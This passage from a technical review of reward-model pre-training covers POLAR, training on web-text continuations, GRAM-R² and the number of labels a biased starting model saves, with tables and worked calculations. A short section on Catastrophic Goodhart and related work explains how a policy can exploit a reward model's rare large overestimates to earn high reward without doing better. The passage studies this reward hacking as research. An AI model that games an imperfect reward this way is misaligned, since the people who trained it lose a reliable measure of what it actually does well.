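The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. With $\beta=1$, an answer that the optimal policy gives 40 per cent of the time and the initial policy 10 per cent has a reward of $\ln 4\approx1.4$ without that term. If the probabilities are 5 and 20 per cent, the reward is −1.4. A reward model therefore needs to measure only how much more likely an answer is under the target policy than under the initial one.

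Developers don't have the target policy, or they would simply use it. Dou and colleagues represent it by a single example of its work, the reference answer, and train the reward model to recognise whether another answer came from the same policy. For each prompt $x$, policy A writes two answers, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and policy B writes one, $B_1$. With $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the pre-training loss is

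$$L_{\text{pre}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,A_1,A_2)-r(x,A_1,B_1)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, except that the reward model now reads two answers at a time, with $A_1$ as the reference.

The formula motivates this loss but does not strictly imply it, though the two are close. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a general result for losses that compare texts from two independent sources. The best possible score is the logarithm of the probability that the preferred source produces a text divided by the probability that the rejected source does. For POLAR, this ratio is roughly how much likelier an answer is to come from the policy that wrote the reference than from another policy in the collection. The collection as a whole takes the place of the initial policy.

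### One triple of answers

Suppose the prompt asks how many legs a spider has. Policy A, a weak model, writes "Six" and "A spider has six legs". Policy B writes "Eight". With "Six" as the reference, the program labels "A spider has six legs" as closer than "Eight". If the reward model scores these two answers 0.8 and −0.2, it gives the label a probability of 0.73. The loss is 0.31, and training reduces it by widening the gap between the scores. The label is correct even though both of A's answers are false, because it records only which policy wrote each answer. If B had written the reference, the program would have labeled a second "Eight" from B as closer than "Six".

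Pre-training thus teaches the reward model to detect differences between policies, and the order reverses when the reference changes. Ranking policies by noise level, as D-REX does, can place a worse policy above a better one. POLAR avoids such errors at this stage because it doesn't rank policies.

Human rankings supply the direction. For each prompt, people rank three answers from best to worst, $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$. The best becomes the reference, and the fine-tuning loss is

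$$L_{\text{fine}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,\tau_1,\tau_2)-r(x,\tau_1,\tau_3)\big)$$

In the example, people might rank "Eight, like all arachnids" first, "Eight" second and "Six" third. If the pre-trained model scores "Eight" at −1.0 and "Six" at −1.5, it assigns the human ranking of these two a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Fine-tuning widens the gap between the scores, and over many prompts the model learns which departures from a good answer matter to people.

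The reward model still needs a reference answer for every prompt when it trains a policy, and it encourages the policy to match that answer in form as well as content. Dou and colleagues report the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's scores for answers to a question about how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The reference is one short, correct sentence. An exact copy scores 0.7 and a rewording −1.3. A correct answer that first spells out the word scores −6.5, and a short wrong answer −9.5. The correct answers all score higher than the wrong one, but the longer correct answer is further from the rewording (5.1 points) than from the wrong answer (3.0 points).

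### 184 policies and 3.6 trillion tokens

The 184 policies were 53 language models trained only to continue text, 53 trained to chat, and 78 snapshots of a single model taken during its training. Most prompts were the openings of ordinary documents, up to 1,024 tokens long. For each prompt, a program picked two policies at random, which wrote continuations of up to 4,096 tokens. The corpus held 3.6 trillion tokens. Only about 1 per cent came from chat models, although those write the kind of answer that people later rank.

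Dou and colleagues trained two reward models, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, from existing language models. They trained the larger one on the whole corpus and the smaller one on 0.94 trillion tokens. For fine-tuning, company staff ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts.

The researchers also trained five small models, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, to see how the pre-training loss changes with scale. The loss followed $L=0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$ for $N$ parameters and $L=2.4\,C^{-0.0342}$ for an amount of computing $C$. Making a model ten times as large lowers the loss by about 9 per cent, and using ten times the computing lowers it by about 8 per cent. Both curves fit the measurements closely. But this loss measures how well a model tells policies apart, so the curves don't predict how fast the model's agreement with people will improve.

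### How much of the STEM gain comes from the reference

In the paper's best-known result, POLAR reached 81.0 per cent accuracy on questions about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), compared with 54.8 per cent for the best earlier reward model. The benchmark has several ranked answers to each question. POLAR receives the top answer as its reference and has to choose between the second and the third.

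The earlier reward models had learned to score answers without a reference. To make the comparison fair, Dou and colleagues tested each model with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result. Adding the reference lowered the average accuracy of Skywork-Reward-27B from 72.4 to 70.6 per cent, and that of InternLM2-Reward-20B from 66.7 to 64.5. On STEM, however, it raised InternLM2's accuracy from 52.4 to 60.7 per cent. This makes the best STEM baseline 60.7 per cent instead of 54.8, and cuts POLAR's lead on STEM from 26 points to 20. The researchers probably chose each model's setting by its average over all subjects.

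Even a baseline that is given the reference has not been trained to use one. A better comparison is with reward models that Dou and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 150,000 rankings, with the reference but without POLAR's pre-training. The table also includes models trained with neither the reference nor the pre-training. Accuracies are percentages. The last column gives the average score over 20 benchmarks of InternLM3-8B, the policy model, after training with each reward model. Its average before training was 56.5.

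| Reward model | Accuracy, all subjects | Accuracy, STEM | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, POLAR | 76.3 | 81.0 | 63.2 |
| 7B, reference but no pre-training | 76.5 | 77.4 | 60.8 |
| 7B, neither | 70.8 | 54.8 | 59.7 |
| 1.8B, POLAR | 74.0 | 79.8 | 62.6 |
| 1.8B, reference but no pre-training | 72.6 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| 1.8B, neither | 63.3 | 59.5 | 57.6 |

Learning to use a reference raised the larger model's STEM accuracy by 22.6 points, and pre-training added another 3.6. Every STEM score in the table is a multiple of 1/84, which suggests the test had only 84 questions, so a 3.6-point gain would be three more correct answers. Across all subjects, pre-training made no real difference to the larger model's accuracy and raised the smaller model's by 1.4 points.

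The reference matters so much here because a good answer to a STEM question usually contains the correct result, so the reference gives the reward model something like an answer key. After pre-training alone, with no human rankings, the 1.8-billion-parameter model got 66.3 per cent right over all subjects, but a ready-made measure of text similarity got 65.5 per cent by picking the answer closer to the reference.

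### Better policies at the same accuracy

Pre-training helped more when the reward models were used to train a policy. It raised the policy's average by 2.4 points with the larger reward model and by about 3 with the smaller one, more than the reference did. These are the strongest results in favour of POLAR. They also show that an accuracy test may tell us little about a reward model's effect in training, since the two larger models that used a reference were equally accurate but produced different policies. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains models to check reasoning steps without labels, also concludes that accuracy is an incomplete guide to a reward model's usefulness. One possible reason is that a policy in training produces answers unlike those in any fixed test, and a reward model trained on the output of 184 policies has been exposed to more kinds of answer.

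POLAR's larger model beat all five earlier reward models with each of four policies. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, rose from 47.4 to 56.3 with POLAR, but only to 49.6 with the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM. POLAR had an advantage in these runs because its references came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, while the earlier reward models again did better without references. The references alone don't explain the results, though, because InternLM3-8B's average stayed at 56.4 when Dou and colleagues trained it to imitate the same reference answers directly. They ran the test without pre-training only on InternLM3-8B, so nobody knows how much of Llama's nine-point rise is due to pre-training.

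A reward model could also use policy recognition as a shortcut. If one language model usually writes the better answer, the reward model can score well by recognising that model's style. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a study of reward models for video, found that in preference benchmarks the identities of the two video generators were enough to predict 74 to 78 per cent of the labels. Compared with human win rates, one reward model trained on human preferences overrated the two generators it had seen in training and underrated two new ones. Ranking three answers from the same policy would guard against this, and the main text of the POLAR paper describes its method that way. According to the appendix, however, most prompts came from existing datasets with two answers each, and the researchers added a third from a leading model, so an answer's source may often have indicated its rank.

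### No measured saving in labels

Dou and colleagues say POLAR needs far fewer labels than other reward models, 150,000 examples compared with tens of millions. Their comparison lists about 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, but they also write that its developers used 80,000 pairs. By that count, POLAR used nearly twice as many labelled examples. The 40 million figure probably belongs to Skywork-Reward-8B's successor, Skywork-Reward-V2. The 15 million listed for WorldPM are forum votes, which needed no annotators.

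The researchers didn't vary the number of rankings either. With 150,000 rankings, pre-training gave a better policy, but they didn't test how many more a reward model without pre-training would need to catch up. Judged by the larger model's average accuracy, it would need no additional rankings.

Pre-training that model also took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, on top of the computing needed to generate the corpus. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $320,000, which would buy between 460,000 and 3.2 million human labels if each cost between 10 and 70 cents. The expense makes more sense for a developer who plans to fine-tune the same pre-trained model for many tasks.

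### A text and its true continuation

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, need no policies to generate their comparisons. Their method, reward-based scaling, cuts web pages about mathematics into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of a chunk serve as a prompt and the other 1,024 as its continuation. Training takes a batch of $B$ chunks at a time, and a program labels each prompt's true continuation as better than the continuations of the other $B-1$ chunks. If $s(p_i,r_j)$ is the score of continuation $j$ after prompt $i$, the loss is

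$$L_{\text{BT}}=\frac1B\sum_{i}\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}-\log\sigma\big(s(p_i,r_i)-s(p_i,r_j)\big)$$

One of the pages contains a problem about finding the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a space diagonal of 56 feet. Its true continuation gives the height as 16 feet. A passage about compound interest from the same batch is easy to reject, but a passage about the diagonal of another box is harder because the reward model has to detect that the numbers don't match. The program would still have labelled the true continuation as better if the page had given a wrong height.

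The researchers used just 11 million tokens, split into about 7,200 chunks. In batches of 32, each prompt is paired with 31 wrong continuations, which gives about 222,000 comparisons in total.

### A gain of 7.7 points from a low start

A reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B achieved the headline gain of 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on mathematics, factual accuracy, following instructions and safety. Most questions offer four answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and the untrained model scored about 28. The table gives the final scores of all four models, in per cent.

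| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on curated preference data, score 64.4 and 74.7 on RewardBench 2 at the same sizes as the two Llama models. Training on web text therefore closed only a small part of the gap. The two Qwen models did better, but they started from higher scores, and their developer had already trained them to follow instructions.

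Fan and colleagues tested several choices on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each figure is the largest gain over the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Setting | Mathematics | Safety | Other subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 8 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Batches of 16 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Batches of 32 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Batches of 32, no splits within sentences | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

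These gains somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The last row gives an overall gain of 0.8, which can't come from a model that gained at least 1.7 in every group of subjects, so the researchers must have taken the peaks from different moments in training. Choosing a peak also requires the benchmark's own labels. The gains also depend on the starting score, which varies with the random output layer. Five untrained models with different random output layers averaged about 26 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 22 to 30.

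Larger batches help because each prompt is paired with more wrong continuations. With batches of 8, the same text gives about 50,000 comparisons instead of 222,000. Beyond a batch size of 16, only results on mathematics clearly kept improving.

Allowing splits in the middle of a sentence made an even bigger difference. The researchers attribute this to which chunks shared a batch. Keeping sentences whole meant discarding many chunks, so the remaining ones in a batch came from unrelated pages and were easy to tell apart. When sentences could be split, neighbouring chunks of a page often stayed in the same batch and gave harder comparisons. But allowing splits also changed where the text was cut, so the experiment doesn't prove that the mix of chunks in each batch was the cause.

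### Keeping scores near zero

The Bradley–Terry loss leaves the overall level of the scores free to drift and rewards ever larger gaps, which is risky when many of the labels have little to do with quality. Fan and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the squares of the scores:

$$L=L_{\text{BT}}+c\,L_{\text{center}},\qquad L_{\text{center}}=\frac1B\sum_i\Big[s(p_i,r_i)^2+\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_i,r_j)^2\Big]$$

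with $c=0.01$. Suppose a true continuation scores 6 and a wrong one 2. The penalty is $0.01\times(36+4)=0.40$. Scores of 2 and −2 have the same gap, but the penalty is only 0.08.

With this centring, the overall gain on RewardBench 2 was 7.7 points instead of 6.4, although mathematics, safety and the other subjects each peaked slightly higher without it. The benefit was clearer when the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from a language model, where the best accuracy rose by 5.4 points with centring and 2.8 without. Shifting all the scores for one prompt wouldn't change which answer wins, so the benefit must come from limiting extreme scores, since a single greatly inflated score is enough to make the wrong answer win.

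### Training policies with an untrained reward model

Fan and colleagues then used the reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B to train two Llama policies on two sets of mathematics problems. Their control was the same Qwen model with a random output layer and no reward training. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
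|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained Qwen | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained reward model raised the smaller policy's score on MATH by 15.2 points, while the untrained one raised it by 13.1. Training on web text therefore added about 2 points here and about 1 in each of the other three columns. A gain in all four columns is encouraging, but matching a Skywork model on some of these tests is less impressive when an untrained model also comes close.

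All these results come from reward models that had seen no preference labels since they started learning from web text. They are evidence that raw text can improve a reward model, but they don't show how many fewer human labels it would then need. The financial saving would be largest when the labels come from human annotators, because labelling with GPT-4o is already cheap. The researchers estimate that using it to generate and label a standard mixture of 849,000 pairs would cost about 5,700 dollars, less than a cent per pair.

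### When the rejected text is unrelated

Li and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind reward-based scaling, have since examined what reward models learn from such comparisons. If the rejected texts come from unrelated passages, the optimal score is the logarithm of how many times more likely a text is after the prompt than in the corpus overall. Suppose a correct solution and a wrong one are each 50 times as likely after a geometry question as in the corpus overall. Both score $\ln 50\approx3.9$, so the reward model has learned what the question is about but not which solution is right.

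In a test with images, a reward model that learned to prefer a picture's own caption to captions of other pictures got 99 per cent of its training comparisons right, yet did worse on a benchmark of human preferences than an untrained model. Creating the rejected caption by changing one fact in the true one, such as a red fence to a blue one, worked much better. A small output layer on a fixed model scored 3 to 4 points higher on one benchmark and 2 to 5 higher on another when trained on 15,000 of these edited pairs than when trained on 15,000 pairs from a curated AI-feedback dataset. The poor results of reward-based scaling with unrelated pages fit this pattern.

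The choice of edits also determined which reward the model learned. Li and colleagues trained one output layer on the most visible half of the range of edits and another on the least visible half. The two had almost the same accuracy on one benchmark, 59.7 and 60.3 per cent, but differed by 6.4 points at spotting false statements about an image.

Training the reward model on the policy's own mistakes helped most in practice. The researchers used a program to check the policy's captions for objects that weren't in the picture, then trained the reward model to prefer the correct captions. Using this model to pick captions lowered the rate of such errors by 5.1 points, although its scores on preference benchmarks fell. As with POLAR, benchmark scores did not reliably reflect usefulness. The result also supports the older practice of collecting labels while the policy trains.

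### Self-training, then a few task labels

A language model can also explain its judgement before giving it. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM-R²*, train a reward model to write a rationale and then name the better of two answers. Human rationales are expensive, so they produce most of them as follows:

1. Train a helper model on 40,500 human-labelled comparisons with written explanations. Given a pair and its label, it writes a justification.
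2. Use the helper to add rationales to a million existing preference labels, and train the reward model on the result.
3. Have the reward model label half a million unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange, keeping only confident majority verdicts over several attempts. The helper then writes the rationales.
4. Retrain the reward model on everything so far, and repeat with new pairs, for three rounds in all.

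This is pseudo-labelling, as in *SURF* and *West-of-N*, and it begins only after a million labels. The finished 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² model scored 85.7 per cent on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2 per cent for a model trained on the same labels without rationales or unlabelled pairs. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the unlabelled pairs from that of learning to reason. Wang, Mu and colleagues left POLAR out of their tests because it needs reference answers, which the benchmarks lack.

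GRAM-R²'s developers varied the number of labels for a new task, which neither POLAR's developers nor the web-text experiments above did. They fine-tuned GRAM-R² on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons about STEM subjects and 2,000 to 8,000 about code. With 1,000 STEM comparisons, it was 17.1 points more accurate than a language model trained on those comparisons alone, and it remained more accurate at every training-set size tested.

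This is the most direct evidence of the three that pre-training can make up for scarce task labels, but the task comparisons came from HelpSteer3, the same dataset used to train the helper to write its rationales. GRAM-R² had therefore learned indirectly from labels for these tasks before it received any of the 1,000 comparisons. A cleaner test would take the new task from a dataset that no earlier stage had used, and include the million labels from step 2 in the total number of labels needed.

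## When a biased start saves labels, and what survives fine-tuning

Reported savings from pre-training range from none to a factor of twenty. Part of this spread arises because researchers made their comparisons at different numbers of human labels, and a calculation with one unknown shows why this matters.

### How many labels a start is worth

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better people find one kind of answer than another. Each human label gives this value plus random noise with variance $s^2$, so the average of $n$ labels has an expected squared error of $s^2/n$. Pre-training supplies a guess with an expected squared error of $b^2$. If the two errors are unrelated, a weighted average that gives the guess weight $w$ has an error of

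$$w^2b^2+(1-w)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

This is smallest when $w=\frac{s^2/n}{b^2+s^2/n}$, where it equals

$$\frac{1}{n/s^2+1/b^2}=\frac{s^2}{n+s^2/b^2}$$

A developer with no guess would need $n+s^2/b^2$ labels to get the same error, so the guess saves $s^2/b^2$ labels, however many the developer collects.

With $s^2=1$ and $b^2=0.01$, the guess is worth 100 labels. A developer who would have needed 105 labels without it needs only 5, a 21-fold saving. One who would have needed 1,000 still needs 900, a 1.1-fold saving. The guess is equally good in both cases, and only the accuracy the developer wants differs. Real results can follow the same pattern. In *WorldPM*, the largest model's gain from forum votes shrank as the number of fine-tuning pairs grew.

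The calculation assumes that human labels are independent and right on average, that their errors are unrelated to those of the guess, and that the goal is to minimize average squared error. Above all, it assumes that the developer knows $b^2$, since the best weight depends on it. Fine-tuning a network has no setting for $w$. The learning rate and the number of passes over the labels determine how far the model moves from its start, and developers usually choose both without an estimate of $b^2$.

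### Misjudging the bias

Suppose the developer assumes a squared error of $b^2$ but the guess really has a squared error of $B$. Putting the assumed weight into the first formula shows that the guess helps only if

$$B<2b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

If the developer assumes $B$ is 0.01, the guess helps with 5 labels as long as the true $B$ is below 0.22. With 100 labels the limit is 0.03, and it approaches 0.02 as the number of labels grows. A guess that is off by 0.5 has $B=0.25$, so it does harm in all these cases. With 100 labels, that guess gets half the weight and the error is 0.065, about the same as using 15 labels and no guess.

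It takes many labels to detect a bad guess. An average of 5 labels is typically off by about 0.45, so a guess that differs from it by 0.5 could still be very accurate. By the time the developer has enough labels to tell, they need the guess much less. They could instead estimate $b^2$ from earlier tasks, if the new task resembles them.

Researchers have proved versions of this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy reward for it. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (2024) shows that no strategy can outperform a standard one that ignores the old data if nothing limits how much the old and new data differ. A better strategy exists once the learner has a valid upper limit on that difference. In *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) prove a similar impossibility for learners that must identify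 the best option with a set level of confidence, as in a clinical trial. Their bias-correcting algorithm needs no more samples than the standard method when the old data mislead, and far fewer when they help.

These proofs apply to guarantees that must hold no matter how misleading the old data are. A developer who has good reason to trust a simulator can still expect to benefit from it, but that reason has to come from outside the data.

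### Old comparisons from an imperfect rater

One way to supply the missing information is to model whoever gave the old labels. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, do this with an algorithm called warmPref-PS. Each of $K$ possible answers is a list of numbers $a$, and its reward is $a\cdot\theta$, where the weights $\theta$ are unknown. The old dataset contains $N$ comparisons from a rater who judges by slightly different weights, $\vartheta$:

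$$\vartheta\sim\mathcal N\big(\theta,\,I/\lambda^2\big)$$

The rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability $\beta$, like the noisy teacher in *B-Pref*. The rater's competence therefore depends on both $\beta$, which is low when choices are careless, and $\lambda$, which is low when the rater has a mistaken idea of what is good. The researchers suggest that $\lambda$ could also describe how closely one user's taste matches that of the general population whose preferences make up the old dataset.

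New feedback arrives as numerical scores instead of comparisons. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a broad probability distribution over $\theta$ and update it on the old comparisons, allowing for the rater's $\beta$ and $\lambda$.
2. Draw one value of $\theta$ from the distribution and choose the answer that would be best if it were true.
3. Receive a score for that answer, update the distribution, and go back to step 2.

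While the distribution is broad, the draws vary and the algorithm tries many answers. It settles on one as the scores accumulate.

The quantity $1/\lambda^2$ corresponds to $b^2$ in the simple calculation. Suppose there is one unknown weight, unlimited old comparisons and no other prior information. After $n$ scores with noise variance $s^2$, the expected squared error is $s^2/(n+s^2\lambda^2)$. If $\lambda=10$ and $s^2=1$, the unlimited comparisons are as informative as 100 scores. More comparisons from the same rater would only make the estimate of the rater's mistaken weights more precise.

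The main guarantee limits regret, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always choosing the best answer. The proof shortlists the answers that either won an old comparison or never appeared in one. It then bounds the chance that the best answer is missing from the shortlist and the shortlist's expected length. For a large dataset from a careful and knowledgeable rater, the regret bound grows only like $\sqrt{\ln K+\ln T}$, where $K$ is the number of answers. With ten answers, this expression rises from 2.6 to 3.4 as $T$ goes from 100 to 10,000, while the $\sqrt T$ in typical bounds rises from 10 to 100. The guarantee requires a finite list of answers, a linear reward, a normal prior and a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known $\beta$. Every answer must also have had some chance of appearing in the old data.

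Agnihotri and colleagues tested a faster approximation of the algorithm on synthetic data. Five comparisons from a rater with a moderate $\beta$ cut regret by 25 to 50 per cent. However, $\lambda$ was 100 in the standard set-up, so the rater's weights had an error variance of only 0.0001. When the researchers tested the effect of assuming the wrong $\lambda$, the true value was 1,000, and trusting such an accurate rater too much can do little harm. They largely did not test the dangerous case, in which the algorithm places too much trust in a badly biased rater.

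They also showed that the algorithm can estimate $\beta$ from the old comparisons and still beat methods that ignore them. It can't estimate $\lambda$ this way, because a rater who consistently prefers the wrong answers leaves a record just as consistent as that of a rater who prefers the right ones. A later thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), extends the approach to comparisons of whole trajectories, which is closer to how robot researchers use preferences.

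### Trying out old reward models

A developer can avoid guessing $b^2$ by checking each old reward model against new human labels. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that $W$ old reward models of unknown quality are available. Their algorithm turns each one into a policy. It uses some of the feedback budget for ordinary learning and the rest for answers from whichever policy currently looks best. The candidates also include a policy trained on the new labels collected so far.

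The old models influence only which answers people compare. The final policy learns from the human labels alone, so an old model's bias can affect it only indirectly, through the choice of comparisons. In reward model pre-training, by contrast, the old judgements shape the weights that fine-tuning starts from.

The method works if a good policy's answers are also informative ones. Huang and colleagues measure this by coverage, the average of $\pi^*(a)/\pi(a)$ over answers from the best policy $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ gives two answers 80 and 20 per cent of the time, a policy that gives them 40 and 60 per cent of the time has a coverage of 1.7, and one that gives them 1 and 99 per cent has a coverage of 64. Labels from the second policy would hardly ever concern the answer that matters most. For a policy whose value is $\Delta$ below the best, they prove that

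$$\text{coverage}\le 1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\frac{\Delta}{\beta},\qquad \kappa(x)=\frac{(x-1)^2}{x-1-\ln x}$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty for drifting from the initial policy. Without this penalty no such bound exists, because a policy can be almost as good as the best one and never give the best answer.

The regret bound has two stages. If there are $W$ old models and the best one's policy is $\Delta_{\min}$ below the optimum, the bound grows like $W\sqrt T$ until about $W^2/\Delta_{\min}^2$ comparisons, and eventually like $\sqrt T$. With four old models and a gap of 0.1, the first stage lasts about 1,600 comparisons, ignoring constants. The later rate holds even with no old models, so their benefit comes early, as in the simple calculation. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that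 the set of policies considered includes the best one.

Those constants can be enormous. With $R=\beta=1$, a policy 0.1 below the best has coverage of at most 1.9. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises that limit to about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

The experiments used a simpler version of the algorithm that picks policies by how often their answers win comparisons. The researchers trained an 80-million-parameter language model to summarise news, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The old "reward models", or sources, were two measures of similarity to a reference summary and two larger language models. After three rounds, the new policy's summaries beat those of a policy trained without transfer 54.0 per cent of the time (±1.2 points). The new policy also did about as well as one that relied entirely on the best source, although the algorithm had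 no advance information about which source was best. By the third round, the algorithm had returned to ordinary learning because the sources no longer helped. The researchers didn't measure how many extra labels would have produced the same small improvement.

### Rare errors and common ones

Average squared error, the $b^2$ in the simple calculation, understates how much a reward model's errors matter, because it averages over answers from a fixed source, while a policy in training moves towards the answers the model overrates.

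Two reward models can have the same average squared error of 0.01 on a policy's initial answers, all of which are really worth 0. One model overrates half of the answers by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1. The other is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 10. The formula behind POLAR gives the best policy under each model, with a drift penalty of strength 1. Under the first model, the overrated half grows from 50 to 55 per cent of the policy's answers, while under the second, the one overrated answer grows from 0.01 to 69 per cent.

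*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to the initial policy and doing no more good. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The policy can then make errors above $t$ happen with probability $c/t$, which adds about $c$ to its average reward, and the penalty for this change shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving the policy.

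The two language reward models the researchers examined seemed to be light-tailed. The researchers also searched for inputs that one of the models badly overrated. Using the best of these inputs 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.03, but the penalty would have been far too high to make this worthwhile. However, the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the theory's reassuring result for light-tailed errors may not apply.

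A policy doesn't jump straight to the optimum, however. It has to find the overrated answer first, and one that gives it once in 10,000 attempts rarely gets the chance. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that such errors matter little even if training takes every possible answer into account, because each answer's effect on the policy is proportional to its current probability. Suppose that two rewards differ by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of answers with initial probability $p$. After training for a time $T$, the resulting policies differ by at most $\epsilon$ in the probability of any outcome, provided that

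$$p\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $B$ is the greatest length of the feature lists that describe the answers. With $\Delta=B=T=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the condition allows an initial probability of about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers this to four in a hundred billion, so the protection weakens quickly as training goes on. The proof covers a single prompt and a simple kind of policy.

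Errors in a reward can also be harmless or useful. Training makes answers that score below the policy's current average less likely, so it seldom matters how far below they score. This fits the earlier finding that confusing two kinds of thrashing does a robot little harm. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even speed up learning if the policy would otherwise settle on that answer. Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to design accuracy measures that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These measures usually predicted a trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes weak.

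The errors in a pre-trained reward model most likely to cause trouble are therefore large overestimates of the reward for behaviors the policy already produces fairly often. Overestimates for rare behaviors become a concern as training gets longer or the drift penalty gets weaker.

### Values inherited from a language model

A preference for certain common words is an error of the first kind. A reward model can inherit such a preference from the language model it is built on, before it sees any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They asked each model 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world, to be answered in one word, and recorded how it ranked words from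 lists compiled by psychologists.

The Llama group ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma group did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. Both patterns reversed for the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized. The ten highest-scoring words of a Gemma-based model included, on average, five about relationships and none about achievement. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. The underlying language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way, even before developers trained the models to follow instructions.

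The ten models also differed in size and training data, so the researchers trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical settings. They later added a Qwen model from Alibaba. The last row of the table describes existing models from another group.

| Base models | Preference pairs | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Present, shrinking with more data |
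| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Smaller than at the start, but still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely overcome |
| Qwen against either | 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, with a special penalty | More than 630,000 | Large |

The penalty in the last row keeps a reward model close to the language model it came from, which may be why the difference lasted. In the run with 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps and then stopped shrinking. One pass over the data took about 4,800 steps, so a complete second pass did not narrow it further.

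The simple calculation suggests one reason. If two developers start from different guesses and use the same $n$ labels, a fraction $k/(n+k)$ of the difference between them remains, where $k=s^2/b^2$. With $k=100$, half of it remains after 100 labels and a tenth after 900. But only labels that bear on the question count towards $n$. Most pairs in a general dataset compare answers about other things, so 100,000 pairs may include few that favour love over freedom or the reverse. Christian and colleagues did not test this, and they list the effect of the data's composition as an open question.

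The study compares reward models with each other, not with people. If two models converge, their starting points no longer matter for that question, but both could still disagree with most people. One-word answers cover only a small part of what a reward model has to judge.

These biases come from learning to predict text, so they are only an analogy for what happens in reward model pre-training. Training on forum votes or simulated labels changes the scores directly, which could implant a stronger bias but also make it easier to correct, since fine-tuning then adjusts the same scores with the same loss. Hejna and Sadigh's robot arm gives a small example of a bias that lasted. Its reward model still favoured reaching for the handle when a shove would have closed the door. To test this directly, researchers could pre-train copies of one language model on different sets of votes, fine-tune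 them on the same human labels, and track how much they still differ.

### How altered captions set the reward

Li and colleagues built a reward model for images and text that is simple enough to show where its preferences come from. A frozen Qwen model represents a picture and its caption internally as a vector $h$, and the reward model scores them as $w\cdot h$. Training changes only $w$, which has 2,048 entries in the smallest version.

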